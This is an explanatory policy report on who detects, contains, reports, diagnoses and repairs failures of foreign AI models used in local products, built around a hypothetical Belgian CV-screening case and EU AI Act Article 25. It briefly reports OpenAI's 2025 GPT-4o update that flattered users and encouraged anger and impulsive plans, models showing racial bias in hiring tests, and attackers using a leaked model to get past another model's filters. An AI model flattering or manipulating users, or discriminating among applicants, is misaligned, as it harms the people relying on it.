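# Who must respond when a foreign AI model fails inside a local deployment

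## What happens when an imported AI model fails, and who is involved?

Many organisations run services on artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies in other countries develop and control. The model does the general work of reading, writing or judging. A local company builds a product around it, and a local employer, bank or hospital uses the product on people. When the service goes wrong, somebody has to notice, stop the harm, tell the authorities where the law requires it, find the cause, repair it and explain to the people affected what happened. This work is called incident response. With an imported model, several companies share the work, usually under more than one legal system, and each may reasonably believe that another is handling the problem.

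### From the model to the person it affects

A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral or Alibaba, develops a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and makes it available to others. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, owns the computers the model runs on. The system provider builds a product on the model, such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot for insurance claims, and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The person whose CV the tool reads or whose claim the chatbot turns down may never have heard of any of these organisations.

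The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, also defines roles for importers and distributors. Under *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online, an importer is a person or company in the EU that puts on the EU market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of a person or company from outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU. Both definitions cover AI systems rather than the models inside them, so a US model can enter the EU inside a Dutch product without any importer. The Act's list of "operators" also has no separate entry for a company that only runs the servers.

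Real supply chains are more complicated than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched more than 13,000 public documents by machine and found links between about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals and has less coverage further from the large providers, so it probably undercounts small firms further down the chain. Many of the organisations have several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models and runs its own chatbot, and a cloud host may also train models and sell applications.

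Knowledge is spread along the chain too. As Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the model's developer knows its limits and known ways of failing, but not what customers will do with it. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that finally uses the product understands its own use best, and may know nothing of faults that someone upstream has already found. Commercial confidentiality keeps some of that knowledge where it is. Other risks arise only when two companies' components meet, in which case nobody had the knowledge to pass on. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that adapts the model and "user" for what the Act calls a deployer, a trap for anyone reading the two side by side.)

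### Three ways a foreign model arrives

The most common arrangement is access through an application programming interface (API), the fixed address and format through which one program calls another. The model stays on servers run by the model provider or a cloud company. The downstream company's software sends it text over the internet and receives an answer, but the company never holds the model itself.

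A local cloud company can also host the foreign model in data centres in the customer's own country or region. It can do this under an agreement with the model provider, or because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its parameters, the numbers that training produced. This keeps the data closer to the customer but adds another company to the supply chain.

The third route is for an organisation to download the weights and run the model itself. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes between the infrastructure host, the integrator and the user, and gives the example of an organisation that acts as its own host, using a self-contained machine that an integrator has set up on its premises. In this case, the model provider may not know that the deployment exists.

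Knowing which country a model comes from therefore helps little in working out whom to contact when it fails. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Alibaba releases its models' weights and also charges customers to run the models on its cloud. One company using an Alibaba model may therefore depend on Alibaba's servers every day, while another may never have contacted Alibaba. Developers can also change how they distribute their models. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but in 2026 it introduced Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API.

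Published weights do not guarantee a stable service when someone else runs them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 API endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) for more than four months, recording every hour the probabilities that each model gave to a single next token, roughly a word or part of one. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the address has changed. The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Since a published set of weights stays the same, the host had probably changed either the version it served or the software around it.

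### The tasks that follow a failure

Security teams already have a routine for incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists preparing for them, detecting, containing and remediating them, and learning from them. A failure that harms people outside the company adds duties towards authorities and towards those people. The work then comes to this:

- **Detect:** notice the fault, and establish that it is more than one odd answer.
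- **Contain:** stop further harm, for instance by switching the tool off or handing its decisions back to staff.
- **Report:** tell the authorities, and the other companies in the chain, what law or contract requires.
- **Diagnose:** find out whether the cause lies in the model, the product around it, the data or the way the deployer used it.
- **Repair:** correct the cause and test that the correction works.
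- **Inform those affected:** tell people what happened to them, so that they can ask for a fresh decision.

Detecting a failure often depends on somebody complaining. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though monitoring was already in place. When a model unfairly rejects an applicant, it produces no error message, and the rejection looks like any other. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the signs of a single failure may be scattered among cloud providers, developers and the applications that use a model's output, with no single company able to see them all.

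Diagnosing a failure requires records from before it happened that show what users entered, what the system did, which settings or permissions had changed, and who approved the changes. A company that quickly resets everything can erase evidence it will need later.

The public seldom learns of AI failures from the companies involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies concerned had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. The filings are meant for investors, so the low figure is not very surprising, and a company may have told its customers in other ways. But the AI Act alone will not keep the public informed, because its reports on serious incidents with high-risk systems go to authorities, not to the public.

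### Responding is one duty, paying is another

The duty to respond determines who must act and how soon, while liability determines who pays for the damage, which a court may take years to settle. Different companies can have the duty and the liability. For example, an employer might owe compensation to a rejected applicant but be unable to repair the model, while the model's provider might repair it without owing the applicant anything.

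Liability law can tolerate some vagueness about roles. In product liability, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, everyone in the chain of commerce can be liable to the injured person, and the court lets them work out afterwards who finally pays. But a faulty tool must be switched off before those questions are settled. If three companies each have a partial duty to stop it and none of them does so on the first day, a later judgment cannot restore the interviews that applicants lost.

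### What the border adds

All of this can go wrong within one country. When the model provider is abroad, the people trying to respond have further difficulties.

A regulator can have legal authority over a foreign AI provider but still have difficulty investigating it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act covers companies that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use in the EU. But the engineers, servers and internal documents may all be in another country, where a European authority can send written requests but cannot simply enter and inspect the premises. To address this, the Act provides for an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out a provider's obligations on its behalf. Wang and colleagues expect open-weight models to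 make the jurisdiction problem worse, since anyone can obtain them anywhere.

Reporting deadlines, and the events that trigger them, also differ between the EU and California. For serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, Sidhu and colleagues give the EU deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death and 15 days otherwise. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU definition requires actual harm, which includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's definition covers certain deception by a model before anyone is hurt, but does not list discrimination. A model provider in San Francisco could therefore face an incident that is serious under EU law but that California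 does not require it to report. The EU rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others.

A deployer can keep its own logs, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes deployers as a source of evidence about failures that a provider's own tests did not anticipate. Those logs record inputs and outputs but not any changes the supplier made to the model. The supplier holds that information and may not share it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that when researchers asked suppliers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI both replied that they could not share details. A paying customer or a regulator has more leverage than an outside researcher and might get a fuller answer.

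Finally, customers can lose access to the model. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Customers who rented it through a cloud company had lost access too, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it still had to re-enable access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, while talks about international partners continued. During those weeks, European customers had no access to either model, and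 neither they nor their cloud hosts could restore it.

Some large European companies spread this risk by mixing suppliers. Siemens, Renault and Orange all use models from several countries, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026). Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own infrastructure to buying a picture in China and taking it home. Running a model this way prevents anyone abroad from switching it off, but it also means that no one there is watching it for faults.

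### A recruitment tool in Belgium

In a hypothetical case, a Belgian employer screens job applications with a tool it buys from a Dutch company. The Dutch company sells the tool under its own name, but the tool uses a US company's model, accessed through that company's API, to read and judge the CVs. One night the US company updates the model. The API address stays the same, and the Dutch company changes nothing. The next morning, the tool starts rejecting applicants with foreign diplomas. The response begins some time later, when a recruiter notices that the shortlists have become oddly uniform.

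Many organisations screen CVs with general-purpose models that they have not adapted to the task, according to Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers changing weights and safety policies behind an unchanged API, after which customers' systems become less accurate or refuse requests they used to handle. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers do not always give an explicit list of the changes, and that they retire model versions within 12 to 18 months. Customers can therefore, at best, stay on the old version temporarily.

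A change of model can also alter who gets an interview. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to each candidate. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, approved those with typically Black names 0.61 points more often, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. The study tested race and gender, not diplomas, and compared separate models instead of one model before and after an update. The gaps it found were a few points at most, so the invented tool, which turns away a whole group, is an extreme case of a real kind of change.

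On the first day, these are the questions.

The Belgian employer, as the deployer, needs to decide whether to stop using the tool immediately and, if it does, who will read the applications already waiting. It also needs to find out how many people the tool has wrongly rejected, and whether it can tell from its own records who they are. Finally, it needs to establish whether it must tell the Dutch company, an authority or the applicants, and in what order.

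The Dutch company, as the system provider, needs to establish whether the fault comes from its own software and instructions or from the underlying model. It also needs to know whether it can return to the earlier version of the model or switch to another supplier's, and whether its other customers are unknowingly rejecting people for the same reason. It must also determine whether the failure legally counts as a serious incident and, if so, when the reporting period began.

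The US company that provides the model has to work out whether a complaint about Belgian job applications is due to a fault in its model or a problem in the customer's product. It also has to establish whether it can undo the change for one customer without undoing it for all, and whether any law obliges it to answer the Dutch company, the employer or a European authority.

Does the case belong to the authorities in Belgium, where the applicants are, to those in the Netherlands, where the seller is, or to the European Commission? And how can any of them obtain the US company's records of the update?

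How would the rejected applicants find out that software turned them down, and that it had changed the night before? Which of the three companies should they write to?

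## Who is able to detect, stop and repair the failure?

The Belgian employer can stop the harm in minutes by switching off the recruitment tool, but neither it nor the Dutch company that sold it the tool can repair the model. The US company can repair it, but the data on its servers does not show that applicants with foreign diplomas are losing interviews in Belgium. Who can do each of these things differs between supply routes, mainly because different companies hold the weights or run the servers.

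| Task | API access | Local cloud hosting | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The deployer sees the wrong decisions. The model provider sees traffic from all its customers, but little of the context. | The deployer sees the wrong decisions and the host sees server faults. The model provider may see nothing. | Only the deployer and the company running the copy see anything. |
| Contain | The deployer stops using the tool, or the system provider disables it. The model provider can restrict or withdraw the model. | As with API access, except that the host can also stop serving the model. The model provider's power depends on its agreement with the host. | The deployer, or whoever runs the copy. The maker has no means of stopping it. |
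| Report | Each company, from its own records. | Each company, from its own records. | Each company, from its own records. The maker may have none. |
| Diagnose | Needs records from every company. Only the model provider knows what changed in the model. | Also needs the host's records of model versions and server software. | The company running the copy can compare versions itself, but lacks the maker's training records. |
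| Repair | The model provider repairs the model. The system provider can work around the fault. | The model provider supplies a new version and the host installs it. If the weights are open, the host can alter them itself. | Whoever runs the copy, by retraining it, replacing it or installing a newer release. |
| Inform those affected | The deployer, which knows who they are. | The deployer. | The deployer. |

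### What the model provider can do

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew on the routines of computer security teams to list what a company can do about a dangerous model it has already released. They were worried about catastrophes, such as a model that helps people design pathogens, but most of the same controls also work on ordinary faults. A provider can block particular customers, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, switch off features, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. It can also go back to an earlier version or retrain the current one.

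The natural first step after a bad update is a rollback, which means returning to the previous version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

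Four days from release to repair is probably close to the best case, because OpenAI owned both the model and the product and had a great many users who could complain. A rollback also removes any improvements in the update for every customer on that version. In the Belgian case, the US company would have to weigh one complaint about job applications against all the customers who are content with the new version.

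Retraining deals with the fault itself but is slower, because the provider has to find the cause, retrain the model and repeat its tests. It may not remove the fault completely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from certain outputs but leaves the underlying ability in place. An output filter is quicker to add, and works when a single output is recognisably bad, such as malware or the genome of a virus. It would not help the Belgian applicants, because "Not suitable for interview" is an ordinary output for a recruitment tool, and a filter cannot detect that the reason was the country on the diploma.

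Restricting or revoking a customer's access takes effect almost at once, as it did when OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the maker of a talking teddy bear, in 2025. The customer and everyone who relies on its product bear the consequences. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown can break downstream applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. Their examples of quick withdrawals are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's model Galactica, which lasted three days, too short a time for many people to come to depend on either.

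A provider can limit the damage by keeping a list of safety-critical customers whose access continues while everyone else's stops. To do this, it has to know who they are. It knows its direct customers from their accounts and bills, but the users of a customer's application are much harder to identify. The US company could therefore cut off the Dutch company and all its clients, but could hardly cut off the Belgian employer alone.

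When a cloud company runs the model, it has some of these controls instead. O'Brien and colleagues say that such hosts may be particularly well placed to monitor a model and shut it down, and they advise developers to plan jointly with any partner that holds the weights. Without such a plan, a developer could roll back its own service while the host kept serving the faulty version for days.

### What the companies downstream can do

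The employer's off switch is the fastest way to stop a failing model, provided somebody on duty is allowed to use it and there is another way to do the work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and want providers and customers to agree on the fallback in their contracts beforehand.

Recruiters at a medium-sized employer can go back to reading CVs themselves, with some overtime and slower replies. Manual work is impossible at a larger scale. Airbnb uses an AI model to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If a person needed two minutes for each, the work would occupy more than 1,000 full-time staff. Airbnb could presumably manage without summaries for a while, but a company that uses a model to make decisions would soon have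 a queue of people waiting for a decision.

The Dutch company can also change the instructions that its tool sends with each CV, for example by adding that foreign diplomas count as equal to Belgian ones. It can write this in minutes, but testing it takes much longer. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance, and removed the line four days after release. A hurried instruction about diplomas might similarly correct the obvious problem while the model still marked applicants down for a foreign employer or address.

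The time needed to change supplier depends on how deeply the model is built into the product. DoorDash, the US food delivery company, uses many Chinese models and estimated that it could replace them in most of its uses almost immediately. IANS reports that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace. The replacement also needs testing, since another company's model may be unfair to a different group of applicants.

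### Pinned versions and silent updates

Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model from an API instead of whichever version the general name currently refers to. If the US company offered this and the Dutch company had used it, the overnight update would not have reached the tool. The Dutch company could have tested the new version on old applications and switched when it was satisfied.

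Pinning a model version has few drawbacks at first, but the customer misses later improvements, including fixes for safety faults. Eventually the provider retires the old version, which forces the customer to move off it by a known date. A customer that stayed on the old version to avoid a fault in the new one needs a corrected version or another supplier by that date.

A pinned version can still give worse answers if something goes wrong on the servers. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had deteriorated. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three infrastructure faults, one of which sent some requests to the wrong servers. Pinning would probably not have protected anybody, because the faults were in how the servers ran the models. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that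 the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, and closed the incident on 17 September.

Customers may also get no warning of a deliberate change. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT, but did not mention the API.

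A downstream company can run its own regular tests. The Dutch company could keep a few hundred pairs of invented CVs, each pair identical except for the country of the diploma, and run them through the tool every morning. A sudden gap between the two groups would appear before any recruiter noticed the odd shortlists. The test is inexpensive, but it only works if somebody has thought beforehand to check for diplomas. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and the model did well on the tests it did run. The company released the model even though a few of its expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

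### Who holds the evidence

Suppose the Dutch company wants to find out whether the update caused the rejections. The obvious test is to run the same applications, with the same instructions, through the old and new versions of the model, repeating each run several times because a model's answers vary. The employer has the applications, and the Dutch company has the instructions if it kept a copy each time it changed them. Only the US company is sure to have the old version, and it may have no right to receive the applications.

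Logs of inputs and outputs may not supply the missing evidence. Jankov and Piernot (2026) note in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that such logs often omit the model version, the prompt, the settings and any later processing that shaped the result. They also write that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence for it. Any of the companies may also have deleted its part of the evidence by the time somebody complains, perhaps to save space or because its contract or privacy policy required it.

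A model provider that wants to help may be unable to look at the relevant conversations. Anthropic, in an account of its 2025 faults quoted by Willison (2025), explains that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see what users typed, especially if the users have not submitted it as feedback. Such controls would keep strangers in California from reading the Belgian applicants' CVs, but they would also hide the examples an engineer needs to find the fault. The practical solution is for the downstream company to select examples, remove the names and send them to the provider. It therefore has to take part in the investigation, even though it cannot repair the model.

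Diagnosis can take weeks even when one company controls everything. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that reduced its quality, and it had reversed or fixed the last of them by 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and the company did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the tool or in its tests. One bug took more than a week to trace. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific examples with making the repairs possible. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses and that several cancelled their subscriptions.

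All three Claude Code faults were in the product around the model, and customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. The Dutch company should therefore check its own software before blaming the update, even if the timing looks suspicious.

### Nobody can recall downloaded weights

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, companies adopt these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. IANS adds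 that neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

The investigators examined three companies closely, and the chairs wanted to warn the public about China, so these figures show how heavily a company can rely on such models, but not how many companies do. Nobody seems to know that number, because free downloads leave no payments to count, and the chairs found much of the use hard to track.

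If one of these models fails, no company in China has a contract to repair it for Airbnb or DoorDash. The company running the copy can retrain it on corrected examples, add a filter or return to an older version. A large technology company has staff who know how to do this, but a small recruitment software company may not. A cloud host can do the same work for all the customers who use its copy.

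The maker can publish a corrected version, but each downloader has to hear about it, download it, redo any adaptations and test the result. Until then, its old copy keeps the fault. The corrected version may also come with different terms. A company can keep using the copy it has if the maker changes its terms, but this gives it no right to the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

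Warnings may also fail to reach the right people, because companies can rename a model when they adapt it. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. Before then, Cursor's customers would not have known that a warning from Moonshot applied to them, although Anysphere would have known and could have acted for them. If several companies in turn adapt and rename a model, there may be nobody in the chain who would recognise the warning. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This would help people find the affected products, but somebody would still have to repair each one.

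The chairs compare the situation with the Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue convincingly that models are harder to trace than equipment. They also argue that models can take months to replace, but DoorDash's estimate suggests that this is too pessimistic for most uses.

O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" once anyone can hold a copy. In one of their hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past the filters on another company's model. That company cannot recall the leaked copies, so it withdraws its own model, obtains a copy of the leaked one, trains its defences against it, and then restores the service. The same approach would work for a faulty recruitment model that others have downloaded,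 because a system provider can control what its own product accepts from the model, whatever happens to the other copies.

Downloaded weights make diagnosis easier. No supplier can change the model overnight, and the company running it can keep every version it has used, along with complete logs. It could compare old and new versions on its own computers without asking permission to use the old one. But it lacks the maker's knowledge of how the model was trained and which faults the maker has already seen.

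### Should duties follow control?

It seems reasonable to require each company to do what it is able to do. The employer would have to switch off the tool, and the US company would have to repair the model. This works well for stopping the harm, because the employer can switch the tool off fastest and can see whom it is rejecting. It also makes little sense to blame a company for not using a control it does not have.

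It works less well for repair, because the US company may not know that anything is wrong. Its duty would achieve little unless the employer had to tell the Dutch company what it had seen, and the Dutch company had to pass this on with examples that an engineer can use. The US company would also have to disclose what it had changed. These duties depend on who holds the records, which may be a company with no power over the model. EU law has some rules on access to such information, but a right of access doesn't help if nobody kept the records.

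If a maker has to respond only while it can alter or stop the model, it could also escape that duty by publishing the weights. A small downloader would then take on work that the maker is far better equipped to do. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers of the most capable models to keep control over access, but customers abroad then depend on a company that can cut them off, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. A more modest option for open models is to require the maker to post warnings and corrected versions on its download page and in its documentation. The maker still controls both after release and knows its own test results, so it could do this even though it cannot reach the copies.

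Shared control has a different problem, since each company may wait for another to act. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the line. Toyota employs everyone on the line and bears the cost of a false alarm. If one Dutch customer could stop a US company's model, customers all over the world would lose access to it. A more workable arrangement would let every customer stop its own use without penalty and give it a named contact at the provider who is authorized to order a rollback.

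Published frameworks cover the developer's role more fully than this contact between companies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) took up the 2023 proposals and stressed that developers need thresholds for acting and continuous logging and monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* gives downstream companies a clearer role. Deployers may need to disable affected applications and coordinate with the provider, while the provider revokes API access, isolates servers or rolls back to a known safe version. Yet three years after O'Brien and colleagues wrote, it still describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It calls for response plans that specify how one company hands an incident to the next and who may order disruptive action.

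The experts behind that agenda ranked such plans third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. They were thinking mainly of security incidents, such as the theft of a model or an attack on its training data, and a recruitment tool that gradually becomes unfair doesn't fit those examples well. But their suggestion that providers and deployers rehearse an incident together would suit this kind of failure. The three companies in the Belgian case could do this in a morning, starting with who answers in California when an employer in Brussels calls at 9 a.m., which is midnight in California.

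## Which company carries the provider's duties under the EU AI Act?

For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act makes one company, the provider, responsible for most of the response. The provider must monitor the system after selling it, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the Act's requirements, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, so the three companies in the Belgian case need to know which of them is the provider. The provider can change after the sale, because a company that renames, alters or repurposes a system may take over the duties from the company that made it.

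The rules on changing roles are in Article 25 of the Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly rewrote. The new wording has been in force since 27 July 2026, but companies need not follow it until the high-risk rules apply. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

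Tools already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The date of the first sale of that type and model determines whether a tool qualifies. A Dutch company that launched its tool in 2026 could therefore keep selling it to new customers in 2028 without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

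### Companies outside the EU

Under Article 2, the Act applies to foreign companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. Placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether free or for money. A US company that sells a Dutch firm access to its model through an API is placing the model on the EU market, even if the model stays on servers in the US.

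The Act also covers deployers in the EU, and it covers providers and deployers abroad if people in the EU use the system's output. If the Belgian employer hired a recruitment agency in India that screened the CVs there with an Indian tool and emailed back a shortlist, the Act would cover both the agency and the tool's maker. This rule about output applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, so a company that keeps its model off the EU market does not come under the Act merely because someone else's product uses it.

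Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it in the EU under its own name, even if only in-house. An employer whose IT department writes a program that sends CVs to a US model and ranks the replies is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that program, and has no vendor to contact when the program fails.

### Three ways to take over the role

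Article 25(1) lists three acts that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or any other company into the provider of a high-risk system.

If a Belgian payroll company resold the Dutch tool under its own brand, it would become the provider, even if it employed no programmers. The two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract. The rule gives customers and authorities a company they recognise, but that company may be unable to repair the tool.

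**Substantially modifying the system.** Before selling a high-risk system, the provider checks that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment tools do this without an outside inspector. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

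*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

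Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, retrain it on the past year's applications, or change the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. Schnurr leaves these cases open and asks the Commission for lists of changes that do and do not count, like those that already exist for medical software. Changes made on the settings screen seem the easiest to classify, since the vendor presumably expected customers to use it. The answer also depends heavily on how broadly the vendor wrote its original assessment, because a broad one allows many later changes before anybody has to reassess the tool.

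A company can also become a provider by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, even without any technical change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and gives it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, which may be only a page long. The system returns a ranked shortlist, and the company is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

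In each case the earlier provider stops being the provider of that system, though it keeps its duties for everything else it sells. Some company therefore always carries the provider's duties, but it may be one that cannot inspect the model's inner workings and has never tested it. To compensate, Article 25 requires other companies to help.

### Who has to help the provider

Two paragraphs of Article 25 create duties to help, and they differ in whom they bind and in how a company can avoid them.

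| | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help | The first provider of an AI system, after another company has taken over the role | Any company that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in a high-risk system |
| What it must give | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing | The information, access and assistance that the provider needs in order to comply, as set out in a written agreement |
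| How it can avoid the duty | By clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one | By making its product public under a free and open-source licence, unless the product is a general-purpose model |

The list of documentation, failure modes and technical access is new. The 2024 text required only "necessary information" and reasonable access, which left much open to dispute. Known failure modes are the most useful item once something has gone wrong. If the first provider's own tests had shown that its system marks down foreign diplomas, it would have to disclose that. The paragraph mentions in particular the conformity assessment, which takes place before a sale, but it also covers the new provider's other obligations under the Act, including correcting faults.

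Article 25(4) matters more in the Belgian case, where the US company supplies a model and has never been the provider of a recruitment tool. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident but puts no equivalent duty on other companies in the chain. Any obligation on the US company to help with the investigation has to come from its written agreement under Article 25(4).

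The Act specifies little about what such an agreement should contain. Schnurr suggests dividing it into what the supplier sends without being asked and what the provider may request. The supplier would announce updates, newly discovered faults and incidents in other customers' products that use the same model. The provider would ask for details when it suspects a problem, including logs from the supplier's side, which a company using an API usually cannot see. The supplier could refuse requests unrelated to a specific obligation under the Act. Otherwise, speculative questions from thousands of customers would delay its answers to urgent ones.

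In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that the European Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed to extend these duties to providers of general-purpose models and to punish breaches. Under the final text, suppliers of AI models also need a written agreement, and authorities can fine companies that break either paragraph up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure.

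On a literal reading, the fine applies only to "providers and operators". A company that makes a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act's definitions, but a cloud host that only runs the servers is neither a provider nor an operator, and neither is a firm that sells training data. The host or data seller may owe the Dutch firm a written agreement without facing this fine if it refuses to sign one.

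### Open weights and intermediaries

The open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models, so Alibaba cannot rely on it for Qwen. If a European recruitment firm downloads Qwen and builds a high-risk tool on it, Article 25(4) appears to require a written agreement between the two companies, even though Alibaba may not know that the firm exists. The requirement applies to both companies, so the firm could be in breach even if it asked Alibaba for an agreement and got no reply.

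Schnurr proposes that the duty should arise only where the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would spare the recruitment firm an impossible task, but it would also free Alibaba from the duty, since a general download licence hardly concerns one firm's recruitment tool. The legislators chose not to exempt open general-purpose models from the rule, but on this reading that choice has very little effect on models that people simply download.

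A similar difficulty arises when the Dutch company rents the US model through a cloud host. Schnurr prefers information to pass along the existing contracts, from the US company to the host and from the host to the Dutch company, because the system provider may not know all the upstream suppliers. This is probably the only workable arrangement for products with many components. But the Act barely specifies what the US company owes the host, and any company in the chain can delay a warning if it has no particular reason to pass it on quickly.

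### How much the escape clause takes away

Under Article 25(2), the first provider has no duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can do this in one sentence, so the duty would depend on whether the company included that sentence.

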